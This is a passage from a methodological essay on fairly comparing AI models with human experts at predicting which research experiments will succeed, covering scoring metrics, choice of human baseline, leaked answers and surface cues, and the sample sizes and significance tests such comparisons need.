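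The Brier score is useful when a group needs the probabilities themselves and not just a ranking, for example to weigh the chance of success against the cost of a test. Suppose 10% of the candidates in a pool are worthwhile, and a model gives each of those a probability of 55% and every other candidate 45%. Its ranking is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.2025 (lower is better). Giving every candidate the base rate of 10% results in a better Brier score, 0.09, but doesn't rank the candidates at all. A group that only needs a ranking can therefore choose the wrong predictor if it relies on the Brier score.

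All these metrics treat every worthwhile experiment as equally valuable, and none accounts for how much computing an experiment takes. When that varies, a predictor with higher precision can still use more computing per worthwhile experiment. Suppose the expert's 30 picks take two days of computing each, the model's 20 picks take four days each, and both find 12 worthwhile experiments. The model has higher precision, but it uses 80 days of computing, or 6.7 days per worthwhile experiment, while the expert uses 60 days, or five per worthwhile experiment. The compute multiplier measures this kind of efficiency.

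The value of a success also determines how far down the list to go. In the first table, taking 30 candidates from the model's list instead of 20 adds two worthwhile experiments for ten more tests. If every test costs the same, this makes sense only when a success is worth more than the cost of five tests. A group that would lose a lot by missing a good experiment should therefore accept lower precision than one whose tests are expensive.

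## Which human baseline should the model face?

Researchers can build several human baselines from the same experts, and beating each one supports a different claim. They can average the experts' individual scores, take a majority vote, let the experts discuss the candidates first, use only the best expert, or let the experts use their usual work tools.

| Human baseline | What a win by the model shows |
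|---|---|
| Average individual | It chooses better than a typical expert working alone |
| Majority vote or average forecast | It chooses better than several experts pooled without discussion |
| Discussing group | It chooses better than a committee |
| Best expert, picked in advance | It chooses better than the best judge the group could have found |
| Experts with tools | It chooses better than experts do in their normal working conditions |

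The most useful baseline is whatever the research group would do without the model. The baseline should be an individual if one senior researcher makes the decisions, or a group that discusses its choices if a panel meets to allocate the budget. Existing studies differ on this. TasteVal compares models with an expert's best attempt, while TASTE includes discussions between pairs of researchers.

### Pooling the experts' answers

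Pooling experts' forecasts usually makes them much harder to beat. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academics to forecast the results of 15 versions of an online experiment. In each version, about 550 people scored points by alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes, and the versions differed in how the researchers motivated them. A single expert's forecasts were off by 169 points on average. Averaging the forecasts of five experts reduced the error to 114 points, averaging 20 reduced it to 99, and averaging all 208 reduced it to 93. Five experts therefore gave almost three quarters of the improvement that all 208 did.

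Averaging forecasts also brings a large gain when the task is to pick the better of two options. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used forecasts by 863 people, mostly economics faculty and PhD students, to compare 161 pairs of policies from seven large randomised experiments. Single experts picked the more effective policy 65% of the time. Averaging ten experts' forecasts raised this to about 82%, and averaging 30 to 86%. If the experts' mistakes had been unrelated, a majority vote of about 30 people would have been right roughly 96% of the time, so shared mistakes limited the benefit.

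Shared mistakes may also explain why the majority vote did so badly in the study by Wen and colleagues. The experts agreed with their own majority about six points more often than coin-tossers would. Over 45 pairs, luck would typically account for only about two points, so the experts did share some opinions. But if the agreement had come from independent skill, each expert would have been right about 71% of the time and their vote about 85% of the time, not 48.9%. More likely, they shared beliefs that didn't help them predict results. Wen and colleagues report, for example, that people were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

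When experts share misleading beliefs, a majority vote can be less accurate than the average expert. Suppose the beliefs mislead experts on 70% of the pairs, where each expert has a 40% chance of being right, and each has a 90% chance on the rest. The average expert is then right 55% of the time, but a vote of five is right only 52% of the time, because voting makes a wrong answer more likely on the misleading pairs. Wen and colleagues don't report the average individual's accuracy, so it isn't clear whether voting helped or hurt their experts. Studies should report the accuracy of both the vote and the average individual.

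The strength of a human baseline also depends on how the experts' judgements are pooled. Otis averaged forecasts of how large each effect would be, so an expert who expected a big difference had more influence than one who expected almost none, whereas a simple vote counts both equally. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a tournament with more than 2,400 participants and 261 geopolitical events, in which prediction market prices were more accurate than the simple average of people's forecasts. Wen and colleagues could have strengthened their human baseline by asking each expert for a probability instead of a choice.

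Discussion might also help by letting experts correct each other's mistakes. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five experts judged 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, predicting whether a repeat of each study would again find a statistically significant result in the same direction. Participants investigated each claim, discussed it and gave a probability. They were right about 84% of the claims, and those who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate. The 84% reflects the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the discussion added. The task may also be easier than choosing new experiments, because the original studies had already produced a result.

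### The luck of the best expert

Wen and colleagues got their higher human baseline, 60.0%, by picking the best expert on each topic according to scores on the same pairs. A baseline chosen this way reflects luck as well as skill, and we can calculate how much luck alone would contribute.

Suppose five people toss a coin for each of nine pairs, which is the average number per topic. Let *F*(*k*) be the chance that one person gets at most *k* pairs right. The chance that all five get at most *k* right is *F*(*k*)⁵, so the best score will average

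Σ (1 − *F*(*k*)⁵) ≈ 6.2, summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = 8

or 69% of nine. There is a 77% chance that at least one of the five gets six or more right, and a 38% chance that someone gets seven or more. Over five topics, the best guessers would average about 31 of the 45 pairs, while the best experts got 27. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that any of the experts had skill.

This calculation assumes that each guess has an even chance of being right, that the five people guess independently, and that every topic has nine pairs. The topics actually had between 6 and 12 pairs, but this makes almost no difference to the total. The independence assumption matters more, because if all five people gave identical answers, the best score would average 50%. The experts did agree more than independent guessers would, so the expected best score for people with no skill is between 50% and 69%, and 60.0%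 is near the middle of that range.

The best expert's score tends to overstate their true accuracy even when the experts have real skill. If five experts each had a true accuracy of 60% and made unrelated mistakes, the best score among them on nine pairs would average 78%. The size of the error depends on the number of experts and how many pairs each one judges, as the same calculation for guessers shows.

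| Guessers to choose from | Pairs judged by each | Average score of the best guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 69% |
| 25 | 9 | 82% |
| 5 | 45 | 59% |

A baseline like this is too generous to the experts, so it is harder to beat than a fairly chosen expert. The system did beat it, which counts in the system's favour, but by only two pairs. Losing to it would have meant very little, because a score of 64.4% would probably also have lost to a baseline that took the luckiest of five coin-tossers on each topic.

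The remedy is to pick the best expert using one set of pairs and measure that expert's accuracy on another. The first set needs to be fairly large. Suppose one of the five experts has a true accuracy of 70% and the other four are guessing. With nine pairs in the first set, the skilled expert would score highest only 56% of the time (with ties broken at random). With 36 pairs, this would rise to about 88%. If there are too few pairs to set some aside, researchers can pick the best expert on all pairs but one, score that person on the remaining pair, and repeat this for every pair.

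### Picking good forecasters in advance

Reputation may be a poor guide to the best expert. In the key-pressing study by DellaVigna and Pope, experts with more citations were no more accurate, and full professors did slightly worse than assistant professors. Having written a paper on a version's topic didn't help either, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than 9 points, or about 5% of the average error. The experts had expected the most-cited researchers to do better.

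*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides much broader evidence for the same conclusion. It analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field made no difference, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

Some evidence favours specialists. UCLA Anderson Review reports on a collaboration in which social scientists forecast changes in society, and those who had published on a topic forecast it more accurately. Expertise could also help more with predicting the results of technical research than with predicting those of key-pressing experiments. An expert who has spent years making language models handle long documents probably knows which methods fail on real data, and DellaVigna and Pope themselves suggest that experts might have an advantage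 in settings with more technical or institutional detail.

Past accuracy is a better guide to forecasting skill than reputation, at least outside academia. DellaVigna and Pope tried to identify good forecasters from their effort, confidence and, most usefully, accuracy on one trial question. They tested this rule on people whose data they hadn't used to create it.

| Forecasters | Average error when 20 people's forecasts are pooled |
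|---|---|
| Academic experts | 101 points |
| Top 20% of students | 76 points |
| Top 20% of online workers | 81 points |

Selecting academic experts in the same way helped little or not at all, perhaps because the experts differed less from one another. The selected students and online workers did better than the experts despite far less training. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reached a similar conclusion about forecasts outside research, where its small elite crowds beat crowds three times their size.

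Expertise helped DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters predict the size of the results. But undergraduates, business students and online workers did about as well as the academics at ranking the 15 versions, which is closer to setting priorities. A model that beats people with impressive publication records may therefore not have beaten the people who are best at this task. A study could test this by giving a large group of researchers and students some trial pairs, then inviting only the most accurate to provide the human baseline.

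### Giving people and models the same conditions

A fair comparison also depends on how well the experts know the exact topic, how much time they have, whether they have a reason to try hard, what they can read and whether they have practised. A shortfall in any of these could make experts look worse than they are, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

*Time.* Wen and colleagues' experts took between 4.5 and 15 minutes per pair. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, students and online workers who finished all 15 forecasts in under five minutes did clearly worse than the rest. Beyond that, students and experts gained little from taking longer. But those forecasters only had to compare versions that differed by about one paragraph, while Wen and colleagues' experts had to understand two technical methods and several benchmarks. DellaVigna and Pope also note that forecasts might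 be more valuable after long deliberation or a pilot study. Research groups often have days to decide on an expensive experiment.

DellaVigna and Pope offered some online workers up to $5 each for accurate forecasts, while others had only a small chance of winning up to $100. The better incentive had no effect on accuracy. This suggests that a bonus wouldn't have made Wen and colleagues' experts more accurate. It isn't strong evidence, though, because online workers with little relevant knowledge may have been unable to forecast better even if they tried harder.

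*Access to the literature.* Wen and colleagues don't say whether their experts could search for papers, as the system did. If they couldn't, the study compared a system that searched the literature with people working from memory. Researchers could measure how much this matters by letting half the experts search and giving them enough time to read what they find.

The hardest question about tools is whether experts may use AI. Banning it makes sense if the aim is to compare the model with unaided human judgement. But many researchers already consult AI models, so a group considering whether to let the model choose its experiments should compare it with experts using their usual AI tools. If experts with access to the model choose better experiments than the model does alone, the group should keep them involved, even if the model beats the same experts when they work without it.

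*Practice with feedback.* DellaVigna and Pope suspect that experts would improve significantly if they made more forecasts and learned how these turned out, but they didn't test this. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other people, but repeat forecasters in general were not. The panel may have improved with practice, or it may have attracted better forecasters. We therefore still don't know how much feedback improves forecasts of research results, if at all. This is a serious gap because experts and trained models differ most in how much practice they have had.

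### Is it unfair to train the model on 6,000 pairs?

Wen and colleagues trained their system on 6,000 pairs with the correct answers before comparing it with experts, who apparently had seen none of those answers. The fine-tuned models that beat journal editors in the study by Gong and colleagues had a similar advantage.

This comparison is defensible. The experts had years of preparation, which included running experiments and watching ideas fail. A model's ability to learn from thousands of examples is also one of the main reasons to use it. An expert taking 9.1 minutes per pair would need 910 hours, or about 23 weeks of full-time work, to get through 6,000 pairs. At the rate Wen and colleagues paid, this would cost around $33,000 per expert. Research groups are unlikely to train their staff this way, so a group deciding whether to use the system can reasonably compare it with experts as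 they are.

However, solved examples teach how the test works as well as research judgement. A model can learn which ideas tend to win when both come from the same paper and the size of each win doesn't count, while an expert may sensibly favour an idea that promises one large improvement. Experts could probably learn these conventions from a few dozen examples. Wen and colleagues gave 50 warm-up examples to the students who checked their data, but mention nothing similar for the experts.

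The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that the model has better judgement, but does little to weaken the claim that a group would get more correct answers by using it. That second claim still holds only if the group's decisions resemble those in the test. If a group cares about large improvements or about ideas from different papers, some of what the model learned won't help.

The comparison would be more informative if experts first practised on 50 pairs with answers, which would take a little under eight hours at the same pace. Researchers could also train versions of the model on 50, 500 and 6,000 pairs. If the practised experts caught up with the model, its lead would have come largely from familiarity with the test. If the model still did better, and its accuracy kept rising with more examples, it would be much more likely that it had learned something about research that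 experts don't pick up from practice of this length.

### What studies should report about the people

Readers can judge these conditions only if a study describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of what to report. It is meant for reports on whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but its questions about human baselines apply equally well to choosing experiments. The checklist draws on earlier work on human baselines by Wei and colleagues and has two levels, a minimum and full credit.

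| Topic | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number, fields and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| The scores | Summary of human performance | Uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent and any problems |

Wen and colleagues describe their experts well. They report how many papers and citations the experts had, how many of the experts had published on their assigned topic, their pay, and the time they spent. But the paper doesn't meet the minimum for conditions, because it doesn't mention a time limit or what the experts could consult.

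For studies with no human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues also ask researchers to explain why people weren't a feasible or useful comparison, and to offer another way to interpret the score. A panel of experts could, for example, agree beforehand on what score would be a cause for concern. A study of prioritisation could similarly ask a research group how accurate a model would have to be for them to follow its choices.

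Even the more careful AI companies have left out some of this information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed in spring 2025. The Gemini report gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores from other sources, the model outscored experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

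One of those added scores comes from a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories that the experts and the model took in different versions. The experts had to identify every correct answer, while the model only had to pick one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 35% and 44% on the harder one. Comparing experts on the harder version with a model on the easier one therefore overstates the model's performance relative to the experts'. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch, but a reader who saw only the two scores could not detect it.

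The three reports are a small sample, all older than the checklist, and the people who assessed them had also helped to write the checklist. Still, poor reporting seems common elsewhere. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers from language-processing conferences in which people graded long texts written by models. Many of the papers left out details needed to repeat the evaluation.

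## Could the model win through leaked answers or surface cues?

A model could beat experts without being good at choosing experiments if its training data contains the answer, a search finds it, or the descriptions of the candidates reveal it. Researchers have only a partial defence against each of these.

| Route | Usual defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Test on results published after the training data ends | A preprint may have appeared earlier |
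| Search | Block search results from after a set date | Some pages have no date, and authors can revise old ones |
| Wording | Rewrite every description in the same format | The content may still show which idea the authors favoured |

Testing on unpublished experiments rules out the first two routes, but the wording can still reveal the answer. These tests are also expensive because someone has to run the experiments, and Wen and colleagues had only 33 pairs of unpublished experiments.

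### Answers in the training data

Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on pairs of ideas in which at least one was published after the model's training data ended, but they don't say whether they dated an idea by its first preprint or by the conference where it appeared. Papers often circulate as preprints for months before the conference, so GPT-4.1 may have seen some of the results.

Researchers also have to repeat the date check for each model. BrainBench, the neuroscience test, uses articles from 2023. The training data of Meta's Llama 2 ended in September 2022, so it could have included the results only in earlier versions such as preprints. But Luo and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Phi-3, which scored 82.5%. It came out in April 2024, so the dates alone can't rule out that its training data included the articles.

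Luo and colleagues therefore looked for signs of memorised abstracts. For each text *X* they calculated

ratio = ZLIB(*X*) / PPL(*X*)

where ZLIB measures how hard the text is for an ordinary compression program, and PPL is the model's perplexity. A high ratio means that the text is hard to compress but doesn't surprise the model, which suggests that the model has memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed signs of memorisation, while the BrainBench abstracts didn't.

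However, this check can't detect a paper that a model saw only once. For some models, Luo and colleagues knew which scientific texts were in the training data, and the ratios for those texts overlapped heavily with the ratios for unseen texts. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store scientific articles as general patterns instead of memorising them. The overlap could also mean that the check is too weak. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series, calls this kind of detection an open research problem and relies on developers to report any leakage.

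Luo and colleagues also checked whether models did better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have a preprint in the training data. The correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03 for the three models they checked. With 200 pairs, this method would usually miss a true correlation as small as 0.1.

The most convincing evidence comes from models whose training data the researchers controlled. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI design, only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The version with 124 million parameters scored 63% on BrainBench, close to the experts' 63.4%, and the version with 774 million scored 72%. Neither model could have seen the test articles, so a model can beat the experts without memorising answers. The larger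 model's lead over the experts was about half that of the general models, which averaged 81.4%. The general models' extra lead could come from their greater size and broader training, or partly from memorised results.

### Answers found by searching

A search tool can find an answer that wasn't in the model's training data. Wen and colleagues limited their system's searches by date, but date filters don't always work. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting events, tested the filters of three search services after the outcomes were known. Exa, which Wen and colleagues used, removed every result it had dated after the cut-off but let through undated results, which were 61% of the total. With Serper, 12% of the results had dates after the cut-off. Tavily gave no dates, so nobody could check its filter.

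These leaks greatly improved the forecasts. Google's Gemini got a Brier score of 0.080 with Exa's filtered results and 0.137 with Tavily's, while always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Both of Gemini's scores were far better than any model or the prediction market achieved with evidence gathered live.

The leak was probably much smaller in the study by Wen and colleagues, who searched only arXiv, a preprint server that dates every paper. But authors can revise an arXiv paper long after posting it, and Wen and colleagues don't say which version they downloaded. The best evidence against a large leak is that OpenAI's o1 and o3 had the same search tool and still scored only about 52%. They should have done much better if the search results had often contained the answers.

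A safer method is to save the search results while the outcome is still unknown, then give every predictor the same saved results. Researchers can also run the model without search results to see what it already knows. In *ForecastGym*, no model without search results beat a constant forecast of 50%, not even GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after all the questions had been settled.

### Traces of editing in BrainBench

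Each BrainBench test pairs an original abstract with an edited version, so a model could look for traces of editing instead of predicting the result. Keeping the edited abstracts consistent was hard. Luo and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 list mistakes from its earlier attempts, including edits that contradicted the abstract's conclusion. People and GPT-4 then checked the finished pairs.

The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so clumsy phrasing in those sentences can't explain most of their success. But an altered sentence might contradict something elsewhere in the abstract, and a model would notice this only by reading the whole text. The experts could have spotted such contradictions too.

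Results from models that Luo and colleagues trained on reversed text add to the doubt about what BrainBench measures. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, the difficulty of each pair for these models barely correlated with its difficulty for experts (0.05, compared with 0.13 for models trained on normal text). The reversed-text models may be using patterns that neuroscientists don't notice or wouldn't consider relevant.

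### Spotting the authors' own method

Wen and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the same paper. Authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the baselines, so a model could do well by working out which method the authors were proposing.

Rewriting the descriptions doesn't prevent this. The authors' method is usually newer, and it may address a weakness of the baseline. The research goal in each pair also comes from the authors' paper, and authors tend to choose benchmarks that suit their method.

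For example, suppose 70 of 100 pairs compare a paper's own method with a baseline, and the paper's own method wins 62 of them. The other 30 pairs compare two baselines. A predictor that always picks the paper's own method, and guesses on the other 30 pairs, would get 62 + 15 = 77 right on average. That would equal the system's 77% without any ability to predict which new ideas will work. Wen and colleagues don't report how many pairs include the paper's own method or how often it wins.

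This cue would be useless to a group choosing among its own candidate experiments, because all of them are new and publication has not filtered out the failures.

One solution is to use only pairs of baselines from the same paper, so that neither idea is the authors' own. This leaves fewer pairs, and the authors may have put more effort into running one baseline than another. Pairing ideas from different papers, as Mule and colleagues did, also weakens the cue but makes the results less comparable.

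Wen and colleagues could also report accuracy on the unpublished pairs separately for new ideas that beat their baselines and new ideas that didn't. Readers could then see whether the system simply favours new ideas.

### How Wen and colleagues tested for surface cues

Wen and colleagues designed three tests themselves. They give the accuracies for these only in a chart.

To check for an effect of recency, they compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won, pairs where the older idea won, and pairs where the two ideas were published within three months of each other. They report that accuracy was not sensitive to recency.

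This is the best evidence that the system doesn't just pick the authors' method. In the example above, suppose the authors' method is always the newer idea and the newer baseline wins half of the 30 other pairs. The predictor that always picks the authors' method would then get these results.

| Winner | Pairs | Correct on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer idea | 77 | 69.5 | 90% |
| Older idea | 23 | 7.5 | 33% |

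A gap of 57 points would be hard to miss, but the test is still indirect. Wen and colleagues had the papers, so they could have compared pairs that include a paper's own method with pairs that don't, but they report no such comparison. Their result may also not apply to other trained models. When Mule and colleagues ran a similar test, all but one of their trained models strongly favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. Mule and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the data and argue that newer ideas are often better anyway.

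Wen and colleagues also tested for length bias by comparing pairs where the longer description won with pairs where the shorter one won. The system had a slight bias, but could still identify long, complicated ideas that didn't work.

*Famous laboratories.* They added the names of ten well-known laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas, and the system's accuracy held up. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training descriptions probably didn't include laboratory names. If so, the system couldn't have learned that cue during fine-tuning, though it could have learned others that were present.

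Wen and colleagues then used a language model to suggest more features that might act as cues. They showed it five pairs at a time, sorted into the ideas the system preferred and the ideas it rejected, and asked how the two groups differed. After 500 rounds, they checked each feature against the whole test set. They kept 289 features and, for each one, compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the winning idea had more of that feature with its accuracy on the other pairs.

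| Feature | Accuracy when the winner had more of it | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 289, on average | 81.3% | 68.5% |
| 34 flagged as possible biases, on average | 82.1% | 61.3% |
| Other 255, on average | 81.1% | 69.4% |
| Advanced mathematics | 79.7% | 73.8% |
| Tailored to a specific type of data or task | 83.2% | 64.6% |
| New framework for learning representations | 81.6% | 61.2% |

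If the system relied on one of these features alone, it would get nearly every pair in the middle column right and do very badly in the last column. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed above 60% on average even for the flagged features, so no single feature explains its success. The system did lean towards these features, by about 13 points on average. This isn't necessarily a fault, since more specialised methods may work better.

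The main problem is that Wen and colleagues dropped any feature that more than 75% of the winning ideas had, or fewer than 25%. A feature that 80% of the winners have would be enough to score 80%, more than the system's 77%, so the upper limit excluded the cues that could explain the whole result. They don't report how many of the 211 dropped features were above that limit.

Wen and colleagues also tested the features one at a time, so their tests could miss a model that combines many weak cues. The tests make it unlikely that the system depends on one simple cue such as length or recency, but Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out that it uses spurious features.

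### A control that sees only surface features

A stronger test would train a second, simpler model without the text of the ideas, using only features of each pair such as the length of the descriptions, the publication dates, the number of mathematical terms and which idea was the authors' own. This model would train on the same 6,000 pairs as the main system, so it could learn to combine the cues, including the strongest ones. Both would then be evaluated on the same test.

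If this control scored 75%, the main system's 77% would be weak evidence of foresight. If it scored 55%, those features could explain little of the result. The main system's accuracy on the pairs the control gets wrong would be especially informative, because a system that used the same cues would get most of them wrong too, while one that understood the methods should still get many right.

A low score for the control would rule out only the features the researchers thought to include. A high score would show that a model can pass the test without understanding the ideas, but the main system might still understand them.

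### Random order and trivial baselines

Even a very simple rule can reveal that a test is broken. Wu, Zeng and colleagues reported problems in their own pilot in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (October 2026). They asked three experts to choose the better item in 250 pairs of visual works, brand designs, book items and technical designs. The format is the same as in the studies of research ideas, although these items aren't experiments.

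| Rule or predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always pick the first item | 95.6% |
| Look for a telltale word in the filename | 91.2% |
| Toss a coin | 50.0% |
| Five AI models, with the items in random order | 94.8% to 97.2% |

Wu and colleagues built the files in a way that put the experts' preferred item first in 95.6% of the pairs. A model could therefore score 95.6% by always choosing the first item, and a reader who didn't know this could mistake a score of 95% for excellent judgement.

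Randomising the order removes the advantage of always picking the first item, cutting that strategy's score from 91.6% to 49.5% on a subset of 107 pairs. Wu and colleagues randomised the order before testing the models, so position can't explain the models' scores. The filenames are a separate problem, and researchers have to clean them before the test.

The models' high scores still mean little, because most of the pairs were too easy. All three experts agreed on 247 of the 250 pairs, and all five models got every brand, book and technical pair right. Wu and colleagues recommend treating a category as unmeasured when every model gets full marks.

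Studies of research ideas should report similar baselines, such as always picking the newer idea, the longer description or the authors' own method. Wen and colleagues scored each pair in both orders, which gives a model no credit for always picking the first idea but can still reward it for following any of those three rules.

### When experts recognise an idea

Experts may also know the answer already, because they have read the paper or heard about the result. Luo and colleagues excluded answers about studies the neuroscientists said they had seen before, answers given in under five seconds, and people who admitted to cheating. The 171 neuroscientists in the analysis should have given 1,026 answers on the pairs written by people, and 1,011 remained, so recognition can't have affected many answers.

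Wen and colleagues excluded a judgement only if the expert had read about both ideas. This rule is too lenient, because an expert who had read only the paper introducing the newer idea may well have seen the table comparing it with the older one. Any such knowledge would have helped the experts, so it can't explain why the system beat them.

Experts can usually say whether a paper looks familiar, so researchers can remove the pairs they recognise, although this screening depends on the experts' memory and honesty. Researchers have no reliable way to find out whether a model has seen a paper, so they cannot remove the pairs it has memorised, which could give it an unfair advantage.

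## How many experiments and experts does a reliable comparison need?

Even in a study with no leaked answers, the weaker side can win by chance. The model may have done well because the candidate experiments happened to suit it, or because the experts in the study happened to be weak. A study may need about 300 candidate experiments to reliably detect a ten-point gap in accuracy. It also needs at least four or five experts, and preferably more, to support a claim about experts in general.

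A margin of error that accounts only for the choice of candidates shows whether the model would probably beat the same experts on similar candidates, but not whether it would beat other experts. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, calculate their intervals by resampling tasks and then resampling runs within each task, but they don't resample experts.

### Was the 45-pair result luck?

The fine-tuned system that Wen and colleagues built was right on 29 of 45 pairs of ideas, and the experts' majority vote was right on 22. They don't report a significance test for this gap of 15.6 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate samples of pairs, the standard error of the gap would be

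√(0.644 × 0.356/45 + 0.489 × 0.511/45) ≈ 0.103

or 10.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −5 to +36 points.

However, the system and the experts judged the same pairs. A pair that both got right, or both got wrong, doesn't help to show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, which one side got right and the other got wrong. If the two sides are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one. With *n* discordant pairs, of which the losing side won *b*, the exact test gives

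*p* = 2 × Σ C(*n*, *k*)/2ⁿ, summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = *b*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of *n*.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this version too cautious. It allows a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a difference, but its actual error rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They prefer the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed, C(*n*, *b*)/2ⁿ, from the *p*-value. Its error rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they checked.

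The system's lead of seven pairs fits several different numbers of discordant pairs.

| Discordant pairs | Won by system – won by experts | Exact *p* | Mid-*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7–0 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| 11 | 9–2 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| 13 | 10–3 | 0.092 | 0.057 |
| 23 | 15–8 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The lead is significant at the 5% level only if there were at most nine discordant pairs, or eleven by the mid-*p* test. If the system and the majority made unrelated mistakes, there would be about 23.

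The published totals don't show whether the lead is significant, because they allow any odd number of discordant pairs from 7 to 39. But it probably isn't. With only two ideas to choose from, a discordant pair is usually one where the system and the majority chose different ideas. Eleven discordant pairs would therefore mean that they agreed on about 34 of the 45, or 76%. The experts agreed with their own majority only 75.1% of the time, even though their own votes counted towards it, and the system probably agreed with it less often than they did.

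The system's lead of two pairs over the best experts can't be significant, however many discordant pairs there were. The most favourable case, a 2–0 split, has an exact *p* of 0.5.

### How many candidates to test

The number of candidates needed depends on how large a gap the study has to detect and how often the two sides differ in correctness. Let *δ* be the gap in accuracy and *D* the share of discordant candidates. The usual formula for McNemar's test, which *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used to plan a comparison of two nutrition questionnaires, is

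*n* = (1.96 √*D* + 0.84 √(*D* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For a ten-point gap and 40% discordance,

*n* = (1.96 × 0.632 + 0.84 × 0.624)² / 0.01 ≈ 310

A more general formula by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives nearly the same answer, about 306.

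| True gap | 20% discordant | 40% discordant | 50% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 630 | 1,250 | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 155 | 310 | 390 |
| 15 points | 70 | 140 | 170 |

Halving the accuracy gap between the experts and the model roughly quadruples the number of candidates needed to detect it. That number also depends on discordance, the share of candidates that only one side judges correctly, which researchers rarely know in advance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the usual range for discordance. It can't be lower than the accuracy gap, and the upper limit is its value when the two sides' mistakes are unrelated. For accuracies of 70% and 60%, the range is 10% to 46%. A cautious study would plan for the upper end.

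By the same formula, 45 pairs were far too few. If the system's true lead over the majority vote were the observed 15.6 points, with 50% discordance, a study of that size would have only about a 31% chance of finding a significant difference. Reaching 80% power with 45 pairs would require a true lead of about 29 points.

A larger study would be affordable. If five experts judged each of 310 pairs at the pace and pay in Wen and colleagues' study, the work would take about 235 hours and cost roughly $8,600. The pairs already have labels, so nobody would have to run new experiments.

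Miller also suggests reducing noise by asking a model the same question several times and averaging its scores. This helps when the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but it can't replace a larger set of candidates. Similarly, having more experts judge each candidate reduces the noise in the experts' average.

### How medical imaging accounts for the choice of experts

Researchers in medical imaging often use multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several radiologists (the readers) interpret scans from many patients (the cases). Usually each radiologist interprets every patient's scans from both imaging methods being compared. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration required such studies to evaluate imaging products before sale.

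Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how the conclusion depends on what the analysis treats as a random sample. They used results from five radiologists who had looked for tears in the aorta with two types of MRI display to plan a new study. It was to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve, which equals pairwise accuracy.

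| Treated as a random sample | Who the result applies to | Patients needed with five radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists and patients | Similar radiologists and similar patients | 213 |
| Patients only | These five radiologists and similar patients | 126 |
| Radiologists only | Similar radiologists and these patients | 166 |

A claim about radiologists in general therefore needs 213 patients instead of 126. With eight radiologists, 134 patients would be enough, but with three, even 2,000 would be too few. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a claim about readers and patients in general. With fewer than four, they advise limiting the claim to the readers in the study.

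The method transfers to prioritising experiments if candidates replace patients and experts replace radiologists. The main difference is that the model judges each candidate without a human reader, so differences between readers affect only the experts' side of the comparison. *Improved diagnostic performance of plain radiography for cervical ossification* handles this with two analyses. The first compares a model with each radiologist individually and treats only the patients as a sample. The second compares the model with the radiologists' average and treats the radiologists as a sample too.

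The medical design applies directly to testing whether experts choose better with a model's help, because each expert can judge candidates both with and without the model.

### When more experts help

Suppose *J* experts each judge the same *N* candidates. The variance of the estimated gap between the model and the average expert is roughly

*σ*²ₑ/*J* + *σ*²꜀/*N* + *σ*²ᵣ/(*JN*)

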